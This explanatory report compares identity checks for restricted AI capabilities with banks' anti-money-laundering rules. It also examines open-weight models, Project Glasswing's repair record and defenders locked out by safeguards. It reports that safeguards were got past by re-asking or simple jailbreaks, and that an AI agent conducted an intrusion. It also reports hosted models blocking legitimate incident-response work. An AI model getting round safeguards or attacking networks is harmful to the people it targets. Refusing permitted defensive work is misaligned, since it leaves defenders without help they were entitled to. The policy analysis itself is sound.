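Most countries base their banking rules on *The FATF Recommendations* (2012, last amended June 2026), a set of standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. Under the rule on customers, which the Caribbean FATF (CFATF) reproduces in *Recommendation 10*, banks may not keep anonymous accounts and must find out several things about each customer.

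Suppose a furniture importer applies for a bank account. The bank collects the company's name, address and registration number, and the name of the person applying on its behalf. It then checks these details against independent sources, such as the company register and the applicant's passport, and confirms that the applicant may act for the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the company Persona to check identities. For Anthropic, Persona checks photo IDs, selfies and company details, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

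Next, the bank looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The importer may belong to a second company that belongs to a third, so the bank has to follow the chain until it reaches a person. Without this step, a businessman under sanctions could hide behind a firm with a harmless name. This seems to be the least developed step in AI. Anthropic doesn't list owners' names among the details an organisation should have ready, though Persona may look them up.

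The bank also asks what the account is for and rates the risk. FATF's examples of possible higher risk have included businesses that handle a lot of cash, needlessly complex ownership and customers whom the bank never meets (AI suppliers meet almost none of their customers). A high-risk customer may have to explain where the money comes from, and a senior manager may have to approve the account. The checks can be simpler for low-risk customers, and since February 2025 FATF has required countries to allow and encourage this. AI developers' access tiers serve a similar purpose, but they depend more on what the user wants to do than on how risky the user seems.

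Once the account is open, the bank compares payments with what it knows about the business. If the furniture importer starts receiving large sums from a casino, someone should ask why. An AI developer can likewise compare a user's requests with the work described in the application.

If the bank can't complete its checks, it must refuse the customer or close the account, and consider reporting the customer to the national financial intelligence unit. It must not tell the customer about a report. An AI developer can also refuse or ban a user, but no equivalent office seems to collect reports about suspicious AI users in general. Developers' legal duties to report are narrower, such as the American duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Unless suppliers adopt the shared exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues propose, OpenAI may never learn that Anthropic has banned an applicant.

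FATF also allows countries to let a bank finish verifying a customer after opening the account if waiting would interrupt normal business. The bank must manage the risk in the meantime, for example by limiting the number, type and size of transactions. Under a similar rule, the water company's defender could complete her checks on the Monday after the attack.

### Checks on rented computing power

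A developer can only check people who use its own models. Someone who wants to train a dangerous model can avoid those checks by renting computing power from a cloud company. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. The threshold would be high enough to exempt most developers, and the government would adjust it as technology changed. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company can suspend access at any time, which is an advantage over restricting chip sales.

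In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. The department hadn't finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

As of July 2026, American export rules still didn't directly regulate access to cloud computing, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The government could attach conditions to chip export licences, and Americans could already need a licence to help train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries under an arms embargo. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of advanced chips when national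 security or foreign policy was at stake.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, including KYC for buyers of computing power among eleven mechanisms for a proposed worldwide system that could halt all training above a set size.

These proposals could help governments find out who is building the most powerful models, but they would do little about people who misuse existing ones. AISI's hacking test, in which an OpenAI model took over a company network at a median cost of $168, used far too little computing power to reach a threshold meant for large training runs.

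The checks are also easier to pass than they look. A cloud company could compare a customer's declared use with its line of business, and ask questions if a biology laboratory, for example, rented an unusually large amount of computing power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this check's effectiveness as low, because a sophisticated buyer can set up or buy a front company in a suitable business. It rates more thorough ownership checks as medium. Those checks depend on the quality of the company data and can't show what happens after the sale.

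### How much crime banks' checks stop

In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol gives the harshest well-known estimate, that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes the underlying figures in *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

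Pol warns that the data are poorly validated, so his findings "cannot be definitive". Nobody knows how much criminal money there is. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, cite a United Nations estimate that authorities capture 0.2% of it and a European police estimate of 1.1%, the highest they found. The European figure is more than ten times Pol's but still very low.

Judge and Kashyap's more important criticism of such figures is that the share of money seized is a poor measure of success. If the rules deterred most criminals from using banks, there would be little to seize. Seizures also don't measure how much banks' records help investigators. In a survey of more than 5,000 staff at six American agencies, 72% had used banks' reports in existing investigations. Criminal investigators at the American tax authority said that the main suspect appeared in such a report in more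 than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution over three years. The reports didn't necessarily solve those cases, since banks report every cash transaction above $10,000, including innocent ones, but they were very likely of some use.

The costs are uncertain too. An often-cited survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, put worldwide spending on financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022. Much of that pays for paperwork of unknown value. American institutions filed just over 60,000 reports of suspicious activity in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022, and Judge and Kashyap can't tell how much of the increase comes from better detection and how much from banks reporting anything odd to protect themselves. They conclude that the system clearly deters some crime but falls far short of what it could achieve.

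This record supports using identity checks for AI to trace people more than to keep criminals out. None of the figures separates the effect of the initial check from that of the monitoring that follows. AI suppliers may also have a harder task than banks in one respect. A drug dealer has to move money repeatedly, which leaves a long trail, while an attacker may need a model for only one weekend.

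### Ten malicious applicants among 100,000

Even when a check is accurate, most of the people it refuses will be honest if very few applicants are malicious. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100,000 people apply for a restricted capability and 10 of them are malicious. A check that stops 8 of the 10 and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else would refuse about 5,000 honest people.

| | Refused | Admitted | Total |
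|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | About 5,000 | About 94,990 | 99,990 |

The share of refused applicants who are malicious is

$$\frac{8}{8+0.05\times 99{,}990}\approx 0.16\%$$

So the supplier refuses about 625 honest people for each malicious one, and a refusal is almost no evidence that someone is dangerous. This is a good reason not to put everyone who fails a check on a shared exclusion list.

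The check still reduces the share of malicious people, from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 47,500 admitted users. Whether that is worth 5,000 wrongful refusals depends on the capability. If each refusal costs an honest person $1,000 in lost work, the total is $5 million, or $625,000 for each malicious applicant stopped. The ransomware attackers described earlier took about $1.2 million from a single victim, but many malicious applicants would presumably achieve nothing. For a capability that could help start an epidemic, the check would be worth far more than it costs.

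A second review of the people refused would help. At half an hour each, it would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of work for one person. Suppose the reviewers cleared 90% of the honest applicants and mistakenly cleared one of the eight malicious ones. The supplier would then turn away about 500 honest people and stop seven attackers, which looks much better than refusing everyone without a second review.

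An identity check alone would probably stop fewer than 8 out of 10 malicious people. Most of them have genuine passports, and the check stops only those who are on an exclusion list, can't produce convincing documents or are afraid to leave their name. To reach 8 out of 10, a supplier would have to add good checks of purpose and affiliation, which would introduce more mistakes.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish how often it wrongly refuses people. OpenAI lists reasons a check can fail, such as an expired document, a blurry photo or details that don't match the account. One applicant complained on OpenAI's user forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that OpenAI refused him even though Persona had verified his identity. He wrote that Anthropic's programme had accepted him at once, and that OpenAI's support staff told him they had no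 way to find out what was wrong. A single complaint doesn't show how common such errors are. OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't give, but an honest applicant who isn't told the reason can't correct a mistake.

### What monitoring adds

A check before access can assess only users' statements and documents, but monitoring also lets the supplier judge what they do with the model. The two malicious users who passed the check in the example still have to use the model to cause harm, and some of their requests will look suspicious.

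Suppliers increasingly look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a jailbreak in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping one will work. Each version may look like an ordinary failed attempt, but the pattern is obvious when they are viewed together. Larger operations, such as espionage or extortion campaigns, may be visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company has seen involved stolen customer credentials. An identity check can't stop someone using stolen credentials, because the account's real owner has already passed it.

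Identity checks also can't help much when someone applies with a false identity or persuades another person to apply for them. Matching a selfie to a passport makes a stolen document harder to use, but it won't reveal that a genuine applicant is acting for someone else or plans to resell the access. Even an in-person visit can fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that in a 2026 American case about smuggled AI chips, a defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Monitoring is more likely to catch borrowed accounts, since the person using one will probably behave differently from the person described in the application.

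Monitoring produces false alarms too. If it flagged both remaining malicious users and 1% of the honest ones, reviewers would have to clear about 950 innocent people. Banks have the same problem. *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) calls false positives a key challenge of transaction monitoring and cites research that found machine learning was still more a hope than a working replacement for the older rules. But a false alarm usually does less harm than a wrongful refusal, because the user can often keep working while someone reviews the alert.

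The supplier has to act quickly, though. In AISI's test, a model typically needed about 15 hours to take over the network, so a reviewer who looked at the alert on the next working day would often be too late. For the most dangerous work, software would have to pause the model until a person decided what to do, so a false alarm would interrupt the user.

### Documents, logs and anonymity

Users give up a good deal of privacy to get these capabilities, starting with a passport or driving licence and a picture of their face. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* explains that the system turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry and matches it against the document. If this data leaks, users can't change their face as they would a password.

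Such leaks have happened at both companies and government agencies. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders had broken into a customer-service contractor's systems and may have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to prove their age. In February 2026 Discord chose Persona for age checks, but backed out after users objected to sharing their IDs with the company. Judge and Kashyap describe how in 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 confidential documents, most of them banks' reports of suspicious activity, from the American agency that collects such reports. Anyone named in those reports had come under suspicion without being told, and perhaps wrongly.

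Verified users also have to let the supplier keep what they type. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for most business customers who previously had an agreement that it would keep nothing. By default nobody at Anthropic can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can in cases such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

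Thirty days is short compared with the years banks keep records, but security work produces unusually sensitive logs. If a tester uses a model to find flaws in a hospital's network, the conversation lists ways to break into that network, and it may be on file while the flaws are still unrepaired. A thief who obtained the logs of many verified testers would have a better collection of unrepaired flaws than most attackers could build.

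The loss of anonymity matters most to people who have reason to fear a government. Suppose a journalist receives a file that she suspects is state spyware and wants a model to analyse it. Analysing hostile software falls under Anthropic's lowest restricted tier, so she might have to provide her passport and describe her work. Anthropic doesn't share identity data for marketing, but it does respond to valid legal demands. A record connecting a dissident's passport to questions about his government's spyware could endanger him, so he might avoid using the model even if nobody ever requested the record.

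This problem is real but fairly narrow. Neither the journalist nor the dissident needs special access for ordinary questions, including many about protecting their own devices. The journalist's newspaper could apply in her place, or a research group that specialises in spyware could examine the file. She could also run an open-weight model on her own computer, though it would probably be less capable. The dissident has fewer of these options and a greater need to stay anonymous.

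The history of banking is another reason for caution. Judge and Kashyap describe the growth of the American rules as "a largely one-way ratchet". In 1970 Congress required banks to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. It extended the rules for the war on drugs and again after the September 2001 attacks, and the government now uses the same systems to enforce sanctions. The $10,000 threshold has never changed, so inflation has brought more ordinary transactions under the rules. Anthropic promises to use identity data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations, but it can't know what its legal obligations will be in ten years.

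### Ways to reveal less

One response is to have an outside company handle the documents. Persona collects and holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, though it can view them, for example to review an appeal. A breach at Anthropic would therefore not expose a store of passports, but one company now holds documents for many others. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has called this kind of concentration a systemic concern. Anthropic's help page gives no figure for how long Persona keeps the data. Deleting the images soon after a successful check and keeping only the result would remove much of the danger, but it would make appeals and investigations harder.

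Another response is to leave the logs with the customer. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which the company planned to make widely available in autumn 2026, a business can store its conversations in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the conversations for signs of misuse and alerts the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer then needs staff to handle the alerts.

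Alerting the customer should work well against disloyal employees and people using stolen passwords, because the customer wants to catch them too. It is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, because a front company alerted to its own hacking would learn what to avoid next time.

OpenAI's version handles this case better. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays with the customer or under the customer's encryption keys, but OpenAI receives a signal that gives the category and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI can then suspend an account without reading the conversation. But it may have to act on very little information, and an innocent customer may have to hand over the conversation to show it did nothing wrong. In *Your data*, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular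 models after written notice.

Both arrangements are for organisations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June retention policy still applies to other subscribers who use Mythos-class models. So a large bank can keep its own logs, but a freelance bug hunter has to trust Anthropic with hers.

A credential that proves one fact about a person without revealing others would help individuals more. A simple form already exists for age checks. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, people who use the identity app Yoti can share only a verified "over 18" attribute, with no name or date of birth.

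The general method relies on digital signatures. Suppose a government office issues a woman a credential with her name, date of birth and the fact that she is over 18. The office combines each fact with its own random number, scrambles the result with a function that is impractical to reverse, and signs the list of scrambled values. To prove her age, she sends a website the signed list, the fact that she is over 18 and the random number for that fact. The website scrambles the fact and number together, finds the result on the list and checks the signature, but it can't unscramble her name or date of birth.

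Two websites that shared their records could still recognise the same signed list. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this. It is a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the user can prove that she holds a valid signature without showing it.

A supplier also has to be able to ban people it can't name. The credential can do this by producing a separate pseudonym for each supplier:

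$$p=H(k,s)$$

Here $k$ is a secret number in the credential, $s$ is the supplier's name and $H$ is another function that nobody can practically reverse. She proves that she calculated $p$ correctly without revealing $k$. She always has the same pseudonym at Anthropic, so a ban there would last. She has a different one at OpenAI, so the two companies can't tell that they have the same customer. This protects her privacy, but it also prevents the companies from using a shared list to exclude her. Designers can make the pseudonyms match across companies, but then the companies can track everyone, including people they never ban.

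For AI capabilities, the harder problem is finding someone to issue the credential. Governments know people's ages, but no office keeps a list of legitimate security researchers. Employers and professional bodies could vouch for their own members, but that would not help people who have neither. Users can also lend their credentials to others. A security tester who names her client in a prompt may identify herself even if her credential does not. Anthropic's identity check does not yet accept digital IDs, including mobile driving licences.

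Anonymous credentials also lose the main benefit of an identity check, which is that investigators can trace an attack to a person. To restore it, a trusted organisation could keep a list of users' real identities and reveal them when a court orders it. That would probably be a reasonable compromise for hacking tools, as long as the organisation kept no other data and the court was independent. The risk to a dissident would depend on which country's court had this power.

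## Whether restrictions hold when other models are available

A check on a user's identity, employer or skill achieves little if the same person can download an equally good model that nobody controls. The fourth premise of the argument for licensing is that people without a licence can't easily get the capability elsewhere. In hacking, this holds for the newest models for about six months at a time. In biology, it never held for many specialised tools, because their developers published them.

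### How far behind open models are

In 2024 Brookings compared open models to pirate radio stations, which are weaker than licensed ones but cheap to set up and powerful enough to reach a neighbourhood. If anything, open models are harder to police, because a model running on someone's own computer doesn't broadcast a signal. The American communications regulator finds pirate stations by sending out vans to trace theirs.

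Open models are also no longer very weak. Using an index that combines many tests of general ability, the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap between the best open and hosted models in early 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions are secret, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

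Several recent estimates cover hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 short tasks and a simulated company network. A complete attack on that network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported results in *The Epoch Brief* from a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added three networks with stronger defences.

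| Test | Open model | Hosted models of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated network, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch's hacking index, October | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| AISI's better-defended networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

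The open models all come from two Chinese companies, Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap then narrowed and has roughly held since.

Open models haven't closed the gap with hosted models, because hosted models keep improving too. On Epoch's hacking index in October, the two best hosted models scored 171, Claude Mythos Preview scored 165, and the open model GLM-5.3 scored 160. A restriction can therefore keep the newest abilities scarce only until open models catch up. If the gap holds, some time in the first half of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can break into AISI's Zero Energy network.

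Open models are also cheaper. AISI calculated that a long attack on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

### Open models and resold accounts in real attacks

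In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers use free-standing software, originally written for red teams, that directs a model through an attack. The NCSC attributes the attacks' low cost largely to the wide availability of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

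A reseller opens or steals accounts with a hosted supplier and sells other people the use of them. The supplier sees only the reseller's account, so checking the owner's identity reveals nothing about the buyers. But the supplier can look for accounts whose requests seem to come from many unrelated people and close them, whereas it can't cut off someone who has downloaded a model. A resold ordinary account still has the model's usual safeguards, but a resold verified account would have fewer. This makes verified accounts more attractive to thieves, which is a good reason for the hardware keys and approved networks that suppliers already require.

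Stricter access to the best models would probably have prevented few of these attacks. The NCSC says the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. AI lets them find in minutes simple oversights that people might previously have missed for years, such as an API left open to anyone. The agency says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also says current attack tools are noisy and so easy to detect, though future ones might not be.

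There is less evidence about individual open models. According to Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by early October, more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. This is a fair point against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and when someone runs a model privately, its developer has no record of that use for investigators to find.

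### Buying time

Supporters of restricted access can accept all this and reply that a restriction only has to last long enough for defenders to prepare.

Suppose a popular program for opening image files contains a flaw that only a very capable model can find. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers and defenders may find the flaw in the same week. The attackers can use it immediately, while the defenders still have to write a fix and get it onto millions of computers. If the defenders get the model five months earlier, they can find the flaw and distribute a fix before attackers can search the program with an equally good model.

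This works for a particular flaw if

$$t_{\text{check}}+t_{\text{fix}}+t_{\text{install}}<L$$

$L$ is the time between the defenders finding the flaw and attackers getting a model that can find it too. The terms on the left are the times needed to confirm that the flaw is real, repair it and get the repair onto users' computers. Finding flaws faster helps only if defenders can also complete these steps fast enough.

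Anthropic tried to create such a lead with Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It forecast that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models of the same class, and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

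The first one came sooner, in mid-August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing and give selected security partners early access, so Z.ai also gave those partners a very short head start. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

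On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the models the company had been expecting "have now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic had predicted that many companies would catch up, and one company doing so in under three months is consistent with that. But one good model that anyone can download is enough to undermine a restriction. The lead over open models lasted less than five months from the launch of Mythos Preview in April.

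### How much got repaired

Anthropic reports some of the flaws it finds to open-source projects and keeps a public record of them. In November, the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in that record, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 flaws but had not yet fixed them (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

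Measured against the total of 37,966, the repair rate looks worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that by October its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 flaws that had been reported to them and were either fixed or still open.

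On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a higher count, with repairs confirmed for 629 of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or about 12%. Some of that rise may come from Anthropic updating its records late. At the average pace up to early November, maintainers would need about 13 years to clear the backlog. On the optimistic assumption that every fix added in November was new and that maintainers kept up that month's pace, they would still need about 11 months, which is about twice as long as the lead.

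These counts leave out what may be the largest benefit. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software without those fixes appearing in Anthropic's record. Large vendors seem to be fixing far more flaws than before. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that major technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

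The problem is mostly a shortage of staff. A large company can assign engineers to a list of flaws, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings can't work on that scale. Anthropic now offers free scans to projects that ask for them, but VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe vulnerabilities.

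Fixing a flaw can also help attackers if users get the update late. For open-source software, the repaired code is often public before the update goes out, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing it with the old code. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser. The model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Someone who merely visited the attacker's web page could have had files stolen from their computer.

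Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours, but preparation and testing had already cost more than $100,000. No provider's safeguards stopped the work. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Ament and colleagues spent about as much on a similar attempt on Google Chrome, but it failed.

Both browsers now send out updates every week. Plenty of software updates far less often, and hospitals and factories may postpone updates because they can't easily switch off their machines. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who argues that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

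### When a delay is worth having in hacking

Delaying access to a model is most useful when its lead over other models is long, repairs are quick and attackers would gain a lot from using it. The lead has been short, roughly four to seven months. That seems to be long enough for companies that have their own engineers and can update their customers' software automatically. It was too short to fix most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, and it would have been too short for old equipment that rarely gets updates, however quickly somebody wrote the repair.

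How much attackers gain from the newest models depends on the target. The criminals in the NCSC's account mostly looked for organisations that had neglected basic security, and cheap models were good enough to attack them. The newest models help much more against a well-defended network, since the two GPT-6 models broke into Zero Energy and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Restricting the newest models therefore gives extra time mainly to organisations that already have decent security. These may be the organisations whose failure would do the most damage, such as banks and power companies, but a badly protected dental practice gains very little.

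For hacking, the evidence supports giving defenders a head start, but only a temporary one accompanied by help with repairs. Paying people to check reports and write fixes would probably make the same five months considerably more valuable than a stricter test for users would. The delay itself also has some value, because attacks that would have happened in those months either don't happen or use worse tools.

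Enforcement is easier when the aim is to prevent accidents. A new hospital employee who fails a competence test has no wish to break the rules, and her employer can forbid her to use other models. So the people a competence test is best at catching are also the least likely to go around it. Some still will if they have a deadline and the approved model keeps refusing, and defenders have turned to an open model for similar reasons. When someone runs an open model on a private laptop, no supplier is watching for mistakes.

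### Biology, where nobody can send out a repair

A software company can repair a flaw on millions of computers overnight, but nobody can protect people from a new virus that quickly. The closest equivalents to a software patch are vaccines, earlier detection of outbreaks and better screening of DNA orders. These can take years to put in place, and a vaccine generally protects against only one disease or a few related ones. A six-month lead therefore gives much less protection than it does in software.

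Many of the tools are also already available. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Bengio and colleagues give the same percentage in the *International AI Safety Report* and add that only 3% of 375 biological tools surveyed had any safeguards. The 61.5% figure comes from a small sample. But the analysis found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers don't seem to have withheld the riskier ones.

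Developers can't take back models that people have already downloaded, and licensing the users of new models wouldn't affect those people. Leaving dangerous data out of a model's training slows down anyone who wants to give their copy dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't stop them, as the retraining of Evo 2 showed.

Restrictions on general language models have the same weakness. The best hosted models may refuse a risky biology question, but an open model only months behind them may well answer it, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did with most questions in *BioTIER*.

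Physical obstacles remain. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has taken an AI design for a new human pathogen through to laboratory validation, and people acting alone still lack the skill and equipment. Building a design usually requires obtaining DNA, and DNA companies can refuse orders, a safeguard that downloaded models lack. That safeguard needs work too, because in one set of tests every AI agent beat the typical human expert at tasks that included getting around it.

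Delay could still be worth more in biology than in hacking, even if nobody used the time to prepare. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a certain model would create a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. Keeping it restricted for six more months would avoid an expected 5,000 deaths. This estimate assumes that the model adds that much danger, which the laboratory trial with novices leaves open, and that equally good models aren't already available.

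For that reason, restrictions make the most sense for unpublished biological tools and data, such as models trained on new laboratory measurements of dangerous viruses. Outsiders can't easily get an equivalent by waiting for the next open release, because somebody would first have to repeat the experiments. The restrictions could therefore stay effective for years, as long as nobody publishes or steals the data.

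## Who is shut out

In July 2026, security staff at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, asked hosted models to help investigate a break-in, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff were skilled and were defending their own systems. Restricting a capability is supposed to give defenders like them a head start over attackers, but only defenders approved by a supplier get it.

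### The responders at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that began with a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, which let the intruder run code on one of the company's machines. From there the intruder collected credentials for other systems and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was carrying out the attack, but did not yet know that the agent was OpenAI's. The company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

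The staff set AI agents to read the whole log of more than 17,000 events and work out which credentials the intruder had touched and which actions were decoys. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company didn't name the models, and Fortune (2026) mentions only one, from a leading American developer.

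The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the logged credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

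OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes for verified defenders by July, and investigating an intrusion is the kind of routine work they cover. Prior verification would probably have got more of the log through. It might not have got all of it through, since OpenAI's tests in August showed that a model can keep refusing sensitive requests after the company removes the filters around it.

Applying for access after the alarm would have been too late, because the intruder needed only a weekend. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier in two days, but has also given a target of seven business days. Even with approval, the staff would have had to send another company a log that referred to stolen credentials, so an approved defender may still want a model that runs in-house.

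Most organisations would find that harder than Hugging Face did. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) puts the model at about 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office computer. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would do for organisations without the hardware to run GLM-5.2. Another replied that four small AI workstations could run it. Even if that is right, an organisation would have to buy the workstations and learn to use them before an attack.

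### Stolen keys at OpenCode

A breach in October shows why suppliers can't drop their safeguards for every account whose user reports an emergency. OpenCode makes a widely used AI programming tool, and its optional Console service stores the keys that let a team use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached an old OpenCode system on the night of 16 October and may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console users. Attackers were still trying to get in two days later.

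Anyone with a copy of a key can use the owner's account until the provider cancels the key. Some users reported charges for requests they hadn't made, in one case $1,700, though OpenCode hasn't confirmed that anyone used the stolen keys. If a customer was approved for fewer refusals, a thief might have gained that access too, unless another control, such as a list of approved networks, prevented it.

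*OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) mentions no refused requests, so it gives no evidence that defenders were again locked out of the models they needed. Verifying OpenCode's staff in advance wouldn't have protected its customers' keys.

### The "safety penalty"

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) builds a general argument on the Hugging Face case. David Bianco writes for Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco. He uses "safety penalty" to mean the friction when safeguards meant to protect the public obstruct legitimate security work, for example when a model won't explain how a piece of malware works. The analyst then has to do the work by hand and loses time during an attack. Bianco argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

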